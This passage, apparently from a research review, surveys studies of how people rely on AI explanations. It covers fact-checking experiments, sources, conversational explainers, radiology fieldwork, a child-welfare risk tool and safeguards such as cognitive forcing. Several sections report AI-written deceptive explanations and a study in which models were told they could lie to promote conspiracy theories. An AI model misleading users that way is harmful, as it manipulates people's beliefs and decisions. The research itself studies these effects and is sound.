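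### Contradictions that give an error away

Some wrong explanations contradict the verdict they are meant to support, which can reveal the error. One claim in the fact-checking experiment was an elaborately worded statement that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called it false, but its explanation gave the same places of death and burial. One participant noticed that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim and rejected the verdict. People who saw only the verdict and explanation sometimes judged a claim correctly even though the verdict was wrong, and the most common reason they gave was a contradiction of this kind (40.7%).

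The paragraph on Brazil had the same flaw. It gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which puts slightly less than half of the continent's people in Brazil. Kim and colleagues found contradictions in 3 of their 12 explanations of wrong answers and in none of the 12 explanations of correct ones. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it didn't or when there was no explanation.

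In the signal model, these results correspond to d = 0.25 and f = 0, where f is the share of correct outputs with suspect explanations. If f really is zero, people can only gain by doubting every answer whose explanation contradicts itself, however accurate the model is. But 12 correct explanations are too few to establish that f is zero, and it could be as high as about 22%.

It is also uncertain how often contradictions would reveal a model's own mistakes. Kim and colleagues chose the answers and asked the model to defend them. A model may include the right population figures while arguing for the wrong conclusion, but if its figures were wrong too, it could write a paragraph with no contradiction. This is less of a concern because Kim and colleagues report that the model gave similar responses when simply asked the questions. The effect still rests on three questions, which may have differed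 from the others in more than the explanation.

Danry and colleagues examined a less obvious flaw, logical invalidity. An explanation is logically valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its stated reasons are true. Suppose an AI labels as true a headline saying that a certain bridge has closed. "The city closed every bridge built before 1950, and this one dates from 1930" is valid even if the city didn't close those bridges. "The bridge dates from 1930 and is popular with tourists" is invalid even if both facts are true, because together they don't imply that the bridge has closed.

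People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid than when it was valid. Deceptive explanations had raised belief by about that much on average, so invalid logic may cancel much of their effect. Danry and colleagues suggest teaching people to recognise invalid arguments.

The evidence for this advice is weaker than it seems. When the AI tried to make people doubt true headlines, the effects of invalid and valid explanations did not differ significantly, and the estimate (−0.31) was in the direction of more doubt for invalid ones. If people had noticed the bad logic and discounted it, they should have believed those headlines more. Also, a reader trained in logic would still accept a valid argument built on false premises, which a language model can easily supply.

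### Arguments for both sides

The last condition in the fact-checking experiment was designed to keep people from accepting a single convincing explanation. GPT-3.5 wrote one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false, and people saw them side by side without the model's own verdict. The claim about Neptune was true when the researchers ran the experiment. In the argument against it, GPT-3.5 counted proposed missions as visits by spacecraft and wrote that the planet's 14 known moons contradicted the claim that it had more than 13.

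When people saw opposing arguments instead of a single reason, their accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims that GPT-3.5 had judged wrongly, but fell from 87% to 73% on claims it had judged correctly. Both differences were statistically significant, although each group had only 16 people.

Which display is better therefore depends on how often the model is right. For 100 claims with GPT-3.5's accuracy of 78%, two-sided arguments would lead to about 5 more correct decisions than a single reason on the claims the model got wrong, and about 11 fewer on the claims it got right. If people reacted to each kind of claim in the same way at other levels of accuracy, the gains and losses would balance at 60%, and a single reason would lead to more correct decisions above that.

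Some of the loss may have come from withholding GPT-3.5's verdict from these participants. A fairer test of the opposing argument would show people the verdict with both arguments. They could then draw on the model's accuracy and still see the case against its verdict.

Participants' comments show what made the arguments useful. In 41.8% of cases, people chose the side that seemed stronger, for reasons such as its being more thorough or the other side containing an obvious mistake. In another 26.9%, both sides supported the same answer. For example, when GPT-3.5 had to argue for the false claim that only one original sled from the film *Citizen Kane* survived and had sold for over a hundred thousand dollars, it wrote that there had been more than one.

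These failures helped people by revealing which side was hard to defend. A more capable model might argue the wrong side without such slips, which would remove the clue. It might also argue the right side more clearly and with better support, so it is hard to predict whether the method would improve.

One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third for career wins. The supporting argument repeated that ranking, and the opposing one gave his rank as fifth. Both were fluent, and a reader who doesn't follow baseball cannot tell which number is right. A debate between the two sides might help if one side could quote a reliable table of results, but not if they only repeated their numbers.

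### Sources and evidence that people can read

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources were the only addition that made people accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. When answers came without an explanation, adding sources raised acceptance of correct answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10.0. The researchers took the sources from Perplexity, an AI search service, and found them to be real, relevant and generally accurate. Sources would not protect people from wrong answers as well if a chatbot invented them or cited pages that repeated its mistake.

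People opened a link for only 22% to 28% of the answers that had them, but those clicks could account for the whole effect. When bare wrong answers came with links, people opened at least one link in 27.9% of cases, so acceptance would fall by 10 points if about a third of those who looked changed their minds. If the links had worked mainly by making answers look credible, they would have raised acceptance of wrong answers as well.

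Adding an explanation undid most of the protection that sources gave against wrong answers. It raised acceptance of wrong answers with sources from 68.2% to 76.9%, and people opened the links slightly less often. Designers who plan to show an explanation still have good reason to add sources, because people who saw both did a little better with correct answers and noticeably better with wrong ones than people who saw only an explanation.

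It is less clear whether to show sources alone or with an explanation. If people responded the same way to a more accurate AI, adding an explanation to the sources would raise overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. Someone who cares most about catching the AI's remaining errors might still leave the explanation out.

Most people read the evidence when it was easier to reach. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check with Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized language model that anyone can download. The screen showed a verdict, the model's certainty as a percentage and two documents that opened with a click. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the model's certainty or uncertainty, and the third saw a sentence that only repeated the verdict and certainty.

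Participants chose between using the AI's verdict on the claim and doing more research, and did not have to decide whether the claim was true. The researchers made this change after early trials in which people read the documents and largely ignored the AI. People may not need the advice when they have the evidence in front of them.

| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
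| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups were not significant. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not lead to overreliance when people have access to evidence. The results are compatible with that, but people given the reasons for the verdict again accepted slightly more of both the correct and the wrong advice, and the experiment could have missed a small effect. Everyone had the documents, so the experiment also can't show how much the documents contributed.

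The reasons given for the AI's certainty were meant to reduce overreliance, for instance by pointing out that two documents conflicted. This was a weak test of the idea because some of the text was hard to follow. One explanation gave the isolated phrase "expended to" as a reason for lower certainty about a claim on wind turbines. Participants described some of these explanations as contradictory and confused.

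Almost everyone opened at least some evidence, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Among those without a real explanation, 83% opened both every time, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. People can therefore use an explanation instead of reading the evidence, which saves time if it summarises the documents correctly but makes errors harder to notice if it doesn't. Some participants did catch errors by comparing the explanation with the documents.

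People who read the documents did not necessarily judge them well. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some people looked for other signs of quality, such as whether a document contained statistics. Language models can easily invent numbers, so this habit would offer little protection outside the experiment.

The fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues more directly supports showing people evidence, because one group saw passages and no AI text. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, that group was right 54% of the time. People who saw the passages along with GPT-3.5's verdict and reason were right 43% of the time, although they spent slightly longer on each claim. The difference comes from two groups of 16, so it is only suggestive.

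### Explanations in conversation

A user who doesn't understand an explanation could ask the AI about it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this helps by asking 306 people to judge ten loan applications. A separate model, which was right 70% of the time, predicted whether each applicant was creditworthy. Participants decided alone, saw the prediction, and decided again.

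One group saw no explanation. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP, counterfactuals and a tool for trying out different applicant details. Two groups could get the same information through a scripted chat with buttons, and in one of these groups the chat also commented on the features the user had considered important. In the last group, people typed questions to GPT-4, which ran the same five methods and put the results into words. GPT-4 only explained the predictions, which came from another model.

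The table uses two ratios from Schemmer and colleagues. RAIR measures how often people switch to correct advice, and RSR measures how often they keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong.

| Interface | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% | 52 min |
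| Scripted chat about the user's own reasons | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% | 45 min |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% | 62 min |

All the explanation interfaces significantly lowered RSR, so people more often gave up correct answers because of wrong advice. Only the scripted chat significantly raised RAIR. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although people with GPT-4 spent nearly three times as long on the study as people without explanations.

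RSR was lowest with GPT-4, and significantly lower than with the dashboard. People in the GPT-4 group were also worst at naming the features that mattered most to the prediction, even though they rated the explanations about as highly as the others did. He and colleagues suggest that a fluent conversation gave people an illusion of understanding. This would also explain why more explanation did not make them more selective.

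The evidence that GPT-4 itself made overreliance worse is weaker. RSR did not differ significantly between GPT-4 and either of the scripted chats, and the researchers added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan. Each person saw only three wrong predictions, because the model was right on 70% of the ten applications. Overall, people with the dashboard and people with GPT-4 also switched to the AI's answer equally often, in 57% of the cases where they had first disagreed with it.

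In a conversation, people can ask for a reason to doubt the prediction, but they may not. Someone who asks only why an applicant is creditworthy will get a list of reasons for the model's answer. The chat that discussed people's own reasons was meant to encourage more critical thinking, but it did not significantly improve reliance compared with the ordinary scripted chat.

### Have newer models been tested?

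Three of these studies let us compare people who saw only an answer with people who also saw a written reason for it. The table gives the change in acceptance, in percentage points. For Kim and colleagues, it uses the answers without sources, and for Warren and colleagues, it uses the reasons for the verdict.

| Study | Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o | +11.0 | +4.6 |
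| Warren and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | +3.3 | +4.0 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | GPT-5.1 | +4.7 | +2.3 |

Every change is an increase, but most are small enough to be due to chance. The smaller effects of GPT-5.1's explanations may reflect the task rather than the newer model, because people judging used cars could look at photographs and draw on experience, while most people answering Kim and colleagues' questions could only guess. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give one group an old model's explanations and another group a new model's explanations for the same answers.

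GPT-5.1 is the newest model named in any of these experiments. The two experiments that found the largest harm from misleading text used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are several generations older. Better models make fewer mistakes, so people will see fewer misleading explanations, but the ones that remain may be more convincing.

A related experiment used several recent models. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and the researchers found no consistent evidence that the true side had an advantage. People who heard the case for the theory rated the AI as more informative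 and collaborative than did people who heard the case against it.

The result was less one-sided than these averages suggest. Arguments against a theory produced more large changes of mind than arguments for it, and a later correction could reverse the effect of the arguments for it. Participants' mock social media posts also improved greatly after a conversation against the theory, but changed little after one in its favour.

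These conversations were attempts at persuasion, and the participants were not deciding whether to accept an AI's advice on a particular case. The conversations do show that recent models can still argue effectively for false beliefs when instructed to. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, many participants caught errors because GPT-3.5 contradicted itself or argued badly for the wrong side. Repeating that experiment with a current model would be especially useful for understanding decisions with AI advice, because it would show whether people still catch errors when the explanations are better written.

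## Interviews, think-aloud sessions and observation at work

When clinicians in Jabbour's experiment accepted biased predictions shown beside heat maps that highlighted irrelevant bones, their diagnoses didn't show whether they had misread the maps or had understood them and accepted the predictions anyway. Researchers can learn more by asking people to think aloud while they read an explanation. In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024) did this with 39 people in Poland, using a model that classified mushrooms as edible or inedible.

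### Mushroom experts and students thinking aloud

The model was a set of gradient-boosted decision trees that used a table of features, such as cap diameter and stem colour, rather than photographs. Participants went through 14 slides. Some only described the data, and others showed SHAP and LIME charts, a counterfactual, and rules listing features that were enough for a prediction.

*Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms* (Bobek, Korycińska and colleagues, 2024) describes the three groups. Thirteen participants were mushroom experts, most of them officially certified to identify mushrooms. Eight were computing students, and 18 studied subjects such as psychology or journalism. Everyone answered questions about the slides. The students, but not the experts, also classified three mushrooms and rearranged the slides into the order they found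 most useful.

All 13 experts said that whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on its species, which the slides did not help them identify. Some stopped interpreting the charts and talked about the biology of fungi instead. The researchers think some of these experts fell back on what they knew because they couldn't read the chart, and others saw no use in it. Experts also speculated about how the AI had assigned each mushroom to a species. They had probably misunderstood the model, whose only outputs were "edible" and "inedible".

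The experts were right to be suspicious of the data. The model was 99.97% accurate on its test set, but many of the 61,069 mushrooms in the data were artificial, generated from a much smaller set of descriptions. They covered only 173 species, an average of 353 entries per species. The researchers split the entries at random into training and test data, so the model had probably been trained on hundreds of entries similar to almost every mushroom in the test. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how it would do in a forest. None of the attribution charts could have revealed this, because they showed which features affected the model's predictions, not where the data came from.

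Students had the opposite difficulty. They tried to work out what the charts meant but rarely connected them to real mushrooms, and skill at reading graphics made no clear difference. A few assumed that competent experts had helped compile the data, a reassuring idea that nothing in the charts supported. Others suspected that ChatGPT had made the data up. Some students who claimed to know a lot about mushrooms said they would abandon that knowledge in favour of the AI.

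Red meant different things on two of the charts, so anyone who carried its meaning from one to the other would have misread the second. On one SHAP chart, red meant that a measurement was high or a feature was present, and a dot's position showed whether the feature counted towards "poisonous". On the LIME chart, red meant that the feature counted towards "poisonous".

In the Linz experiments, people who knew more about mushrooms did not make better decisions with explanations. The Polish interviews suggest this may be because experts use their knowledge to judge the whole system rather than the output in front of them. An expert who finds every explanation inadequate has no more reason to reject a wrong output than a correct one. But a table of statistics is very different from a photograph with similar pictures beside it, and experts might well have used those pictures to check individual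 identifications.

### The changes people asked for

Students wanted titles, legends, stronger colour contrast and an introduction to each chart explaining how to read it. Experts asked for better data, including where each mushroom grew and more of its visible features. Most people in all three groups said the explanations were the hardest data graphics they had ever seen.

The students most clearly favoured the rules. None of them removed the rules from the presentation, most left them at the end as a summary, and four moved them forward so that readers would reach something understandable sooner. According to one rule, the AI would call a mushroom edible with 97.2% certainty if it had all the listed features. That figure measures how consistently the model gives this answer for mushrooms that fit the rule, not how likely they are to be safe. Even if it did measure safety, about 1 in 36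 such mushrooms would be inedible or poisonous, so a forager who relied on this easily understood rule would be taking a serious risk.

Such requests are good evidence of what confuses people, but much weaker evidence of what would improve their decisions. In *Fool Me Once?*, doctors preferred the written reasons that misled them more. Ratings can also conflict with behaviour. The mushroom experts rated the explanations as fairly understandable, although some had avoided interpreting the charts.

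Thinking aloud slows people down, and they can only report what they can put into words. In this study, university teachers interviewed students, which Bobek and colleagues acknowledge may have affected the answers. The researchers also counted how often each theme came up, which doesn't show how many people misunderstood a chart. Still, a recording made while someone reads is better evidence than a remark made afterwards, such as the festival visitors' comments that they had looked mostly at the similar pictures.

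The public dataset, *XAI-FUNGI*, contains the interview transcripts, the students' answers about the three mushrooms and how certain they were. Other researchers could use it to check whether students who misread a chart also classified more mushrooms wrongly. They could not tell whether the charts had helped, because there are at most 78 answers and no group worked without explanations.

### Unexplained marks in three radiology departments

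In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied radiologists at work in a large American teaching hospital. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours there and watched 40 radiologists make over 1,000 diagnoses. Three departments used different AI tools, all based on neural networks, and none of the tools gave reasons for its results. The radiologists formed their own opinions before looking at the AI's, which differed from theirs in most of the cases the researchers saw.

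| Diagnosis | What the AI showed | What radiologists did when they disagreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Circles on a CT scan | Examined each circled area and regularly changed their diagnosis |
| Breast cancer | Shapes on a mammogram | Glanced at the marked areas and usually dismissed them |
| Bone age in children | An age in years and months | Looked at the X-ray again and rarely changed their assessment |

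The lung radiologists routinely checked the AI's circles by zooming in, scrolling through neighbouring slices of the scan, changing the contrast and looking at older scans. One had missed three areas that the AI marked. After checking, he accepted two and rejected the third. Another recognised two marked areas as pieces of bone that can look like a tumour. These radiologists valued the tool so much that when it failed to load one afternoon, a colleague messaged and then phoned a technician to ask for the result.

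Breast radiologists could also zoom in and compare older images, but each assessed over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case. Checking for another 20 seconds per patient would have added more than half an hour to the day. They found that the tool marked a lot of harmless tissue. When it did not mark an area that worried them, they did not feel able to cancel a biopsy on that basis.

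The bone-age tool gave its users the least to check. Radiologists compared a single X-ray of the hand with textbook pictures for each year of age, while the tool might give an age of "11 years 8 months". They didn't know which bones it had used or how it could be so precise. The developers' published work showed that the algorithm could produce a map of the areas that mattered most, but the hospital had not installed this feature. A map might have settled the radiologists' argument about whether the tool used the wrist, but it would not have shown whether the age was right.

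Lebovitz and colleagues describe all three tools as opaque, and none explained why it had marked an area or chosen an age. But a circle on a scan still shows users where to look, and in the chest X-ray experiment with 220 physicians, the researchers counted a box around a suspicious area as an explanation. The lung tool therefore gave its users something close to what some laboratory experiments test, while the bone-age tool gave only an answer.

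The three departments differed in so many ways that it is unclear which difference mattered most. The lung radiologists had richer images, and more time than the breast radiologists. They also thought the AI was good at noticing things they missed. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest all of these as possible causes and leave separating them to later research.

The study also can't show which department used its tool best. The researchers had no long-term records of the patients' health, so they couldn't tell how often the AI was right. By ignoring their tool, the breast radiologists may have saved time or missed cancers, depending on how accurate it was.

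### Wrong risk scores on a child-welfare hotline

A software fault at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study how people at work respond to wrong advice. The hotline's staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. According to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), the hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year, and mistakes are serious because an unnecessary investigation burdens a family and a missed danger can lead to a child's death.

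In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gives most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. Two predictive models estimate how likely each child is to be the subject of another report or to be placed outside the home, and the screen shows the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the case is also labelled a mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a display of scores and labels, with no attribution or written reason for the score.

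The fault sometimes made the tool read zeros where the database held other values, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were far enough off to add or remove the mandatory label. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

Staff decisions changed after the tool was introduced, so staff were paying some attention to it. Yet they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overruling it required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told them which scores were wrong, but they could draw on the caller's account, which the models did not use, and on the same records from which the tool calculated its scores. A worker who saw several earlier reports in a family's file had reason to doubt a low score, even without an explanation.

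Staff were less likely to follow wrong scores, but they may still have followed many of them. The recalculated score is also only another estimate of risk, and departing from a wrong score does not prove that the decision was right. Some differences between the scores arose because information about the case, such as who was suspected of harming the child, had changed since the call. A score that conflicts with the records is probably also easier to notice than an ordinary error by a model that processed the records correctly.

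### Where workplaces differ from experiments

In both kinds of study, people use advice better when they can check it easily. The lung radiologists could check a circle much as the factory workers in Senoner and colleagues' experiment checked a marked spot on a circuit board. Agreement with the AI also reassures people in both. When the AI's result matched their own, the radiologists felt more certain and quickly finished the report, so nobody would have looked again for a tumour that both had missed.

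Findings conflict more on what people do when they disagree with the AI. In most experiments with wrong advice, people accept too much of it, whereas the breast and bone-age radiologists mostly ignored theirs. They had years of practice in these tasks and would have to answer for the result, while a participant in an online experiment usually risks a few cents. One lung radiologist asked how anyone could trust a machine that much when "at the end of the day, you're still responsible". The setting does not seem to be the whole reason, though, since the psychiatrists who ignored most recommendations in the antidepressant experiment did so with invented patients.

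The hotline staff also resisted wrong advice better than Jabbour's clinicians, whose accuracy fell 11 percentage points with biased models. Both groups had other information about the case. The hotline staff may have been more alert because they used the tool every day, or because the fault produced errors that were easier to see. The two studies also measured different things, so comparing them doesn't show that explanations make people worse at catching errors.

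Neither the hospital nor the county compared decisions made with explanations to decisions made without them, so this workplace evidence cannot show what an explanation adds. The tools also predate the common use of general-purpose language models, so they gave no written reasons and users could not ask them questions.

### What records from deployed systems could add

Recent studies of systems that show explanations have recorded what people do as well as what they think, but the evidence is still limited. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports on clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics who used a tool showing how a patient's risk had changed over time and which features mattered most. The researchers logged what users did and analysed screen recordings of 12 of them. Junior clinicians took about 32% less time per task with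 the tool and paged through patient lists less than senior ones. Only three of the 12 were junior, so one unusually quick person could account for much of this. The faster work could also mean that the explanations helped them find what mattered, or that they checked less.

Questionnaires leave the same uncertainty about decisions. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects questions from earlier studies. For one item classed as a measure of reliance, clinicians say whether they would test a patient's field of vision less often if they had an algorithm's predictions. They are forecasting their own behaviour before anything depends on it.

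Counting how often people open an explanation would not show whether it is useful either. A radiologist who opens it in 5% of cases may be choosing the doubtful cases in which it is useful, or may have given up on it. To tell which, a hospital would have to link each opening to the radiologist's first opinion, the final diagnosis and what the patient turned out to have.

Months of use could also change how people react. Suppose an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, and its explanations look suspect for 60% of its errors and 10% of its correct outputs. A radiologist who reads 100 scans a day would see an average of 9.9 suspect explanations for correct outputs and 0.6 for errors, or more than 16 false alarms for every real one. After a few weeks, ignoring them all might seem sensible. People have no chance to learn this habit in a half-hour experiment where a third of the advice is wrong.

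A hospital could measure the effect by showing the AI's prediction in every case but hiding its explanation in a random half. With about 400 wrong predictions, 200 in each half, it could estimate how much the explanation changes the rate at which radiologists overrule errors, to within roughly 10 percentage points. At an error rate of 1%, that would take 40,000 scans, which 20 radiologists reading 100 a day each could finish in 20 working days. Finding out which predictions were wrong would take far longer, because a missed cancer may not be found for years. A test at the hotline would be harder still, because the county may never learn what an investigation would have found in a case its staff closed.

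## Risks for high-stakes decision support, and the safeguards that have been tested

Before a hospital can measure how explanations affect its staff, the system's designers have chosen which explanations to show, which cases to test them on and which results to report. Each of these choices can produce a system that looks safe in testing but misleads its users.

### Choosing the explanation that users like

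Designers often compare explanations by asking people which they prefer, or by giving them a proxy task, such as predicting the AI's answer from its explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether either method identifies the explanation that leads to better decisions. It used the fat-content task mentioned earlier, in which a simulated AI explained its answer with either four pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

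In the proxy task, 183 people knew the meal's true fat content and predicted what the AI would say. They were right 64% of the time with either explanation, but 62% preferred the version with pictures. Another 102 people judged the meals themselves, and most of the 65 who saw explanations preferred the version with lists.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
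| Preferred this version | 37% | 63% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The 15-point difference in the last row is statistically significant, but the 3-point difference above it is not. A designer who followed these users' ratings would have chosen the version that let more errors through. In the proxy task, people preferred the better version, though their predictions were equally accurate with both. Each person saw only about three wrong answers with each kind of explanation, but *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* reports that a repeat of both experiments gave the same main results.

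Ratings matter in one respect, because people may stop reading an explanation they dislike, but ratings are also easy to manipulate. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues cite a criminal-justice experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid its bias. Suppliers who compete on user ratings therefore have a reason to leave out explanations that would expose a fault.

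### Testing only correct outputs, or averaging over all of them

If the researchers had tested only correct answers, they would have missed the weakness of the ingredient lists, which would have looked at least as good as the pictures. Developers can easily make this mistake, because correct outputs are plentiful and make the best demonstrations.

Average accuracy also hides the weakness. The AI was right about 75% of the time, so the figures imply that people were right about 74% of the time with pictures and 73% with lists. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would be right more often with lists (79%) than with pictures (77%), even though they would still miss more of the AI's errors with lists.

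An average can also stay the same while one kind of mistake replaces another. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, with advice prepared using GPT-4 that was right 70% of the time. They analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence they want before saying yes:

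- sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)
- criterion = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes people found, F is the share of absent themes they wrongly reported, and Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. People with a lower criterion need less evidence to say yes.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between people with and without AI. But AI recommendations lowered people's criterion for reporting a theme by 0.19, and recommendations with an explanation and a measure of uncertainty lowered it by 0.34. A person with a sensitivity of 1 and the published baseline criterion of 1.16 would find 25% of the real themes and wrongly report 5% of the absent ones. Lowering the criterion by 0.34 would raise these figures to 37% and 9%.

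If "yes" means naming a suspect, this change nearly doubles the number of innocent people accused. If it means sending someone for another scan, finding more cancers may be worth the false alarms. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but their participants seem to have started out very reluctant to say yes, so the recommendations may have made them more balanced. Whether that is harmful depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

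### Treating approval as a check

An organisation may count a person's approval of an explained output as a second, independent check. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) shows the danger of this. In an online experiment, 199 people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal and replace it. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. On those meals, people working alone found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation.

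Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who worked independently and got about half of those 50 cases right would correct about 25 errors. A reviewer who reacted like the participants who saw suggestions with explanations would correct 4. In both cases, the records would show that a person had reviewed all 1,000 outputs.

Records can also overstate how much attention people paid to the AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment in which 35 clinicians decided which emergency treatments injured children needed. A narrator described each patient, and the AI's recommendations appeared at the end. In 134 of the 408 decisions meant to include a recommendation, the clinician answered and moved on before it appeared. A database that stored the recommendations beside these decisions would suggest that the clinicians had considered them.

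Keeping such records may make people more willing to accept the AI's advice. Some of the clinicians worried that they could face legal consequences or lose their colleagues' trust if they ignored a documented recommendation. One surgical resident expected to be more afraid to go against the AI as a junior doctor.

Explanations can strengthen the impression that someone has checked the output, because they provide something to check. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examines physicians' use of CORA, a language model that retrieves and cites medical sources. It concludes that a citation meant to help people scrutinise an answer can replace that scrutiny. The study had no group without citations, so it can't show how much of the false reliance they caused.

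### Making people commit, wait or ask

Warren and colleagues divide attempts to reduce overreliance into two groups. Some make people consider the evidence for themselves, and others tell people more about the AI and how reliable it is.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three safeguards of the first kind, which they call cognitive forcing. Some people had to choose an ingredient before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others had to click a button to see it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient. The figures for correct suggestions are calculated from the published averages.

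| AI's suggestion | No AI | Shown immediately | Commit, wait or ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three safeguards reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions from 64% to 48%, and none was significantly better than the others. Even with the safeguards, people did much worse than people without AI on the meals where the AI was wrong. People found the system more complex with the safeguards, and those who liked and trusted it more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

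If people reacted the same way to a better AI, the safeguards would prevent as many errors as they caused when the AI was right about 80% of the time. At 95%, they would cause about five errors for every one they prevented. That could still be worthwhile if the prevented error is a missed cancer and the new ones lead to unnecessary scans. The estimate of how many errors the safeguards cause when the AI is correct is uncertain because it comes from rounded averages.

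Buçinca and colleagues warn that the safeguards mostly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking. That holds when a correct answer means choosing both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. On finding the ingredient alone, those people gained 21 points when the AI was wrong and the others gained 17, a small difference.

The added time depends on the workplace. For the breast radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed, a 30-second wait per patient would add at least 50 minutes to the day.

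The trauma experiment shows how strongly people can hold on to a first answer. When clinicians had chosen wrongly and then saw a correct recommendation, they switched to the right answer in 15 of 66 cases, a RAIR of 0.23. When they had chosen correctly and then saw a wrong recommendation, they kept their answer in 29 of 31 cases, an RSR of 0.94. Committing to an answer first may have protected them from bad advice but also led them to reject much of the good advice. Their expertise and the time pressure may also explain the results, and the experiment had no group that saw recommendations first.

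### Giving evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller proposed a more radical change, called evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The system helps people narrow down the options and then gives them evidence for and against any option they want to examine, without having to recommend one. A doctor might ask for the evidence for and against pneumonia, and then ask the same about heart failure.

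*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested a version of this with 302 people who judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw the model's prediction with an explanation, another saw only the explanation, and the third saw evidence for and against each price range.

| What people saw | Agreed with a wrong prediction | Disagreed with a correct prediction |
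|---|---|---|
| Prediction and explanation | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Explanation only | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence on every option | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Hiding the prediction reduced agreement with errors by about 20 points in both groups. Showing evidence for every option helped mainly by preventing most of the loss on correct predictions. It also produced slightly better estimates overall and took no longer than the ordinary display.

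People who avoid a wrong price range may still choose another wrong one, so the 20-point reduction overstates the gain in correct decisions. The evidence can also mislead. For one expensive house, all the evidence supported a medium price, and in a follow-up study everyone who saw evidence on every option chose medium. Removing the recommendation doesn't help when the model's mistake has already shaped the evidence.

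In a second, less encouraging trial, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. The evaluative group could press two buttons to see the evidence for and against. Their average error score was 0.230, compared with 0.173 for people who saw only the AI's estimate and 0.200 for people without AI (lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25). These differences were not statistically significant. The evaluative group also took about 10 seconds longer per case than people who saw only the estimate.

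Kornowicz does not report results separately for correct and wrong estimates, so the trial can't show whether the evidence protected people from errors. Only 63% of the evaluative group opened both sets of evidence every time. In the housing trial, people didn't have to open the basic evidence, which may partly explain its better results. The housing trial also had a high share of wrong predictions, so there was more overreliance to reduce.

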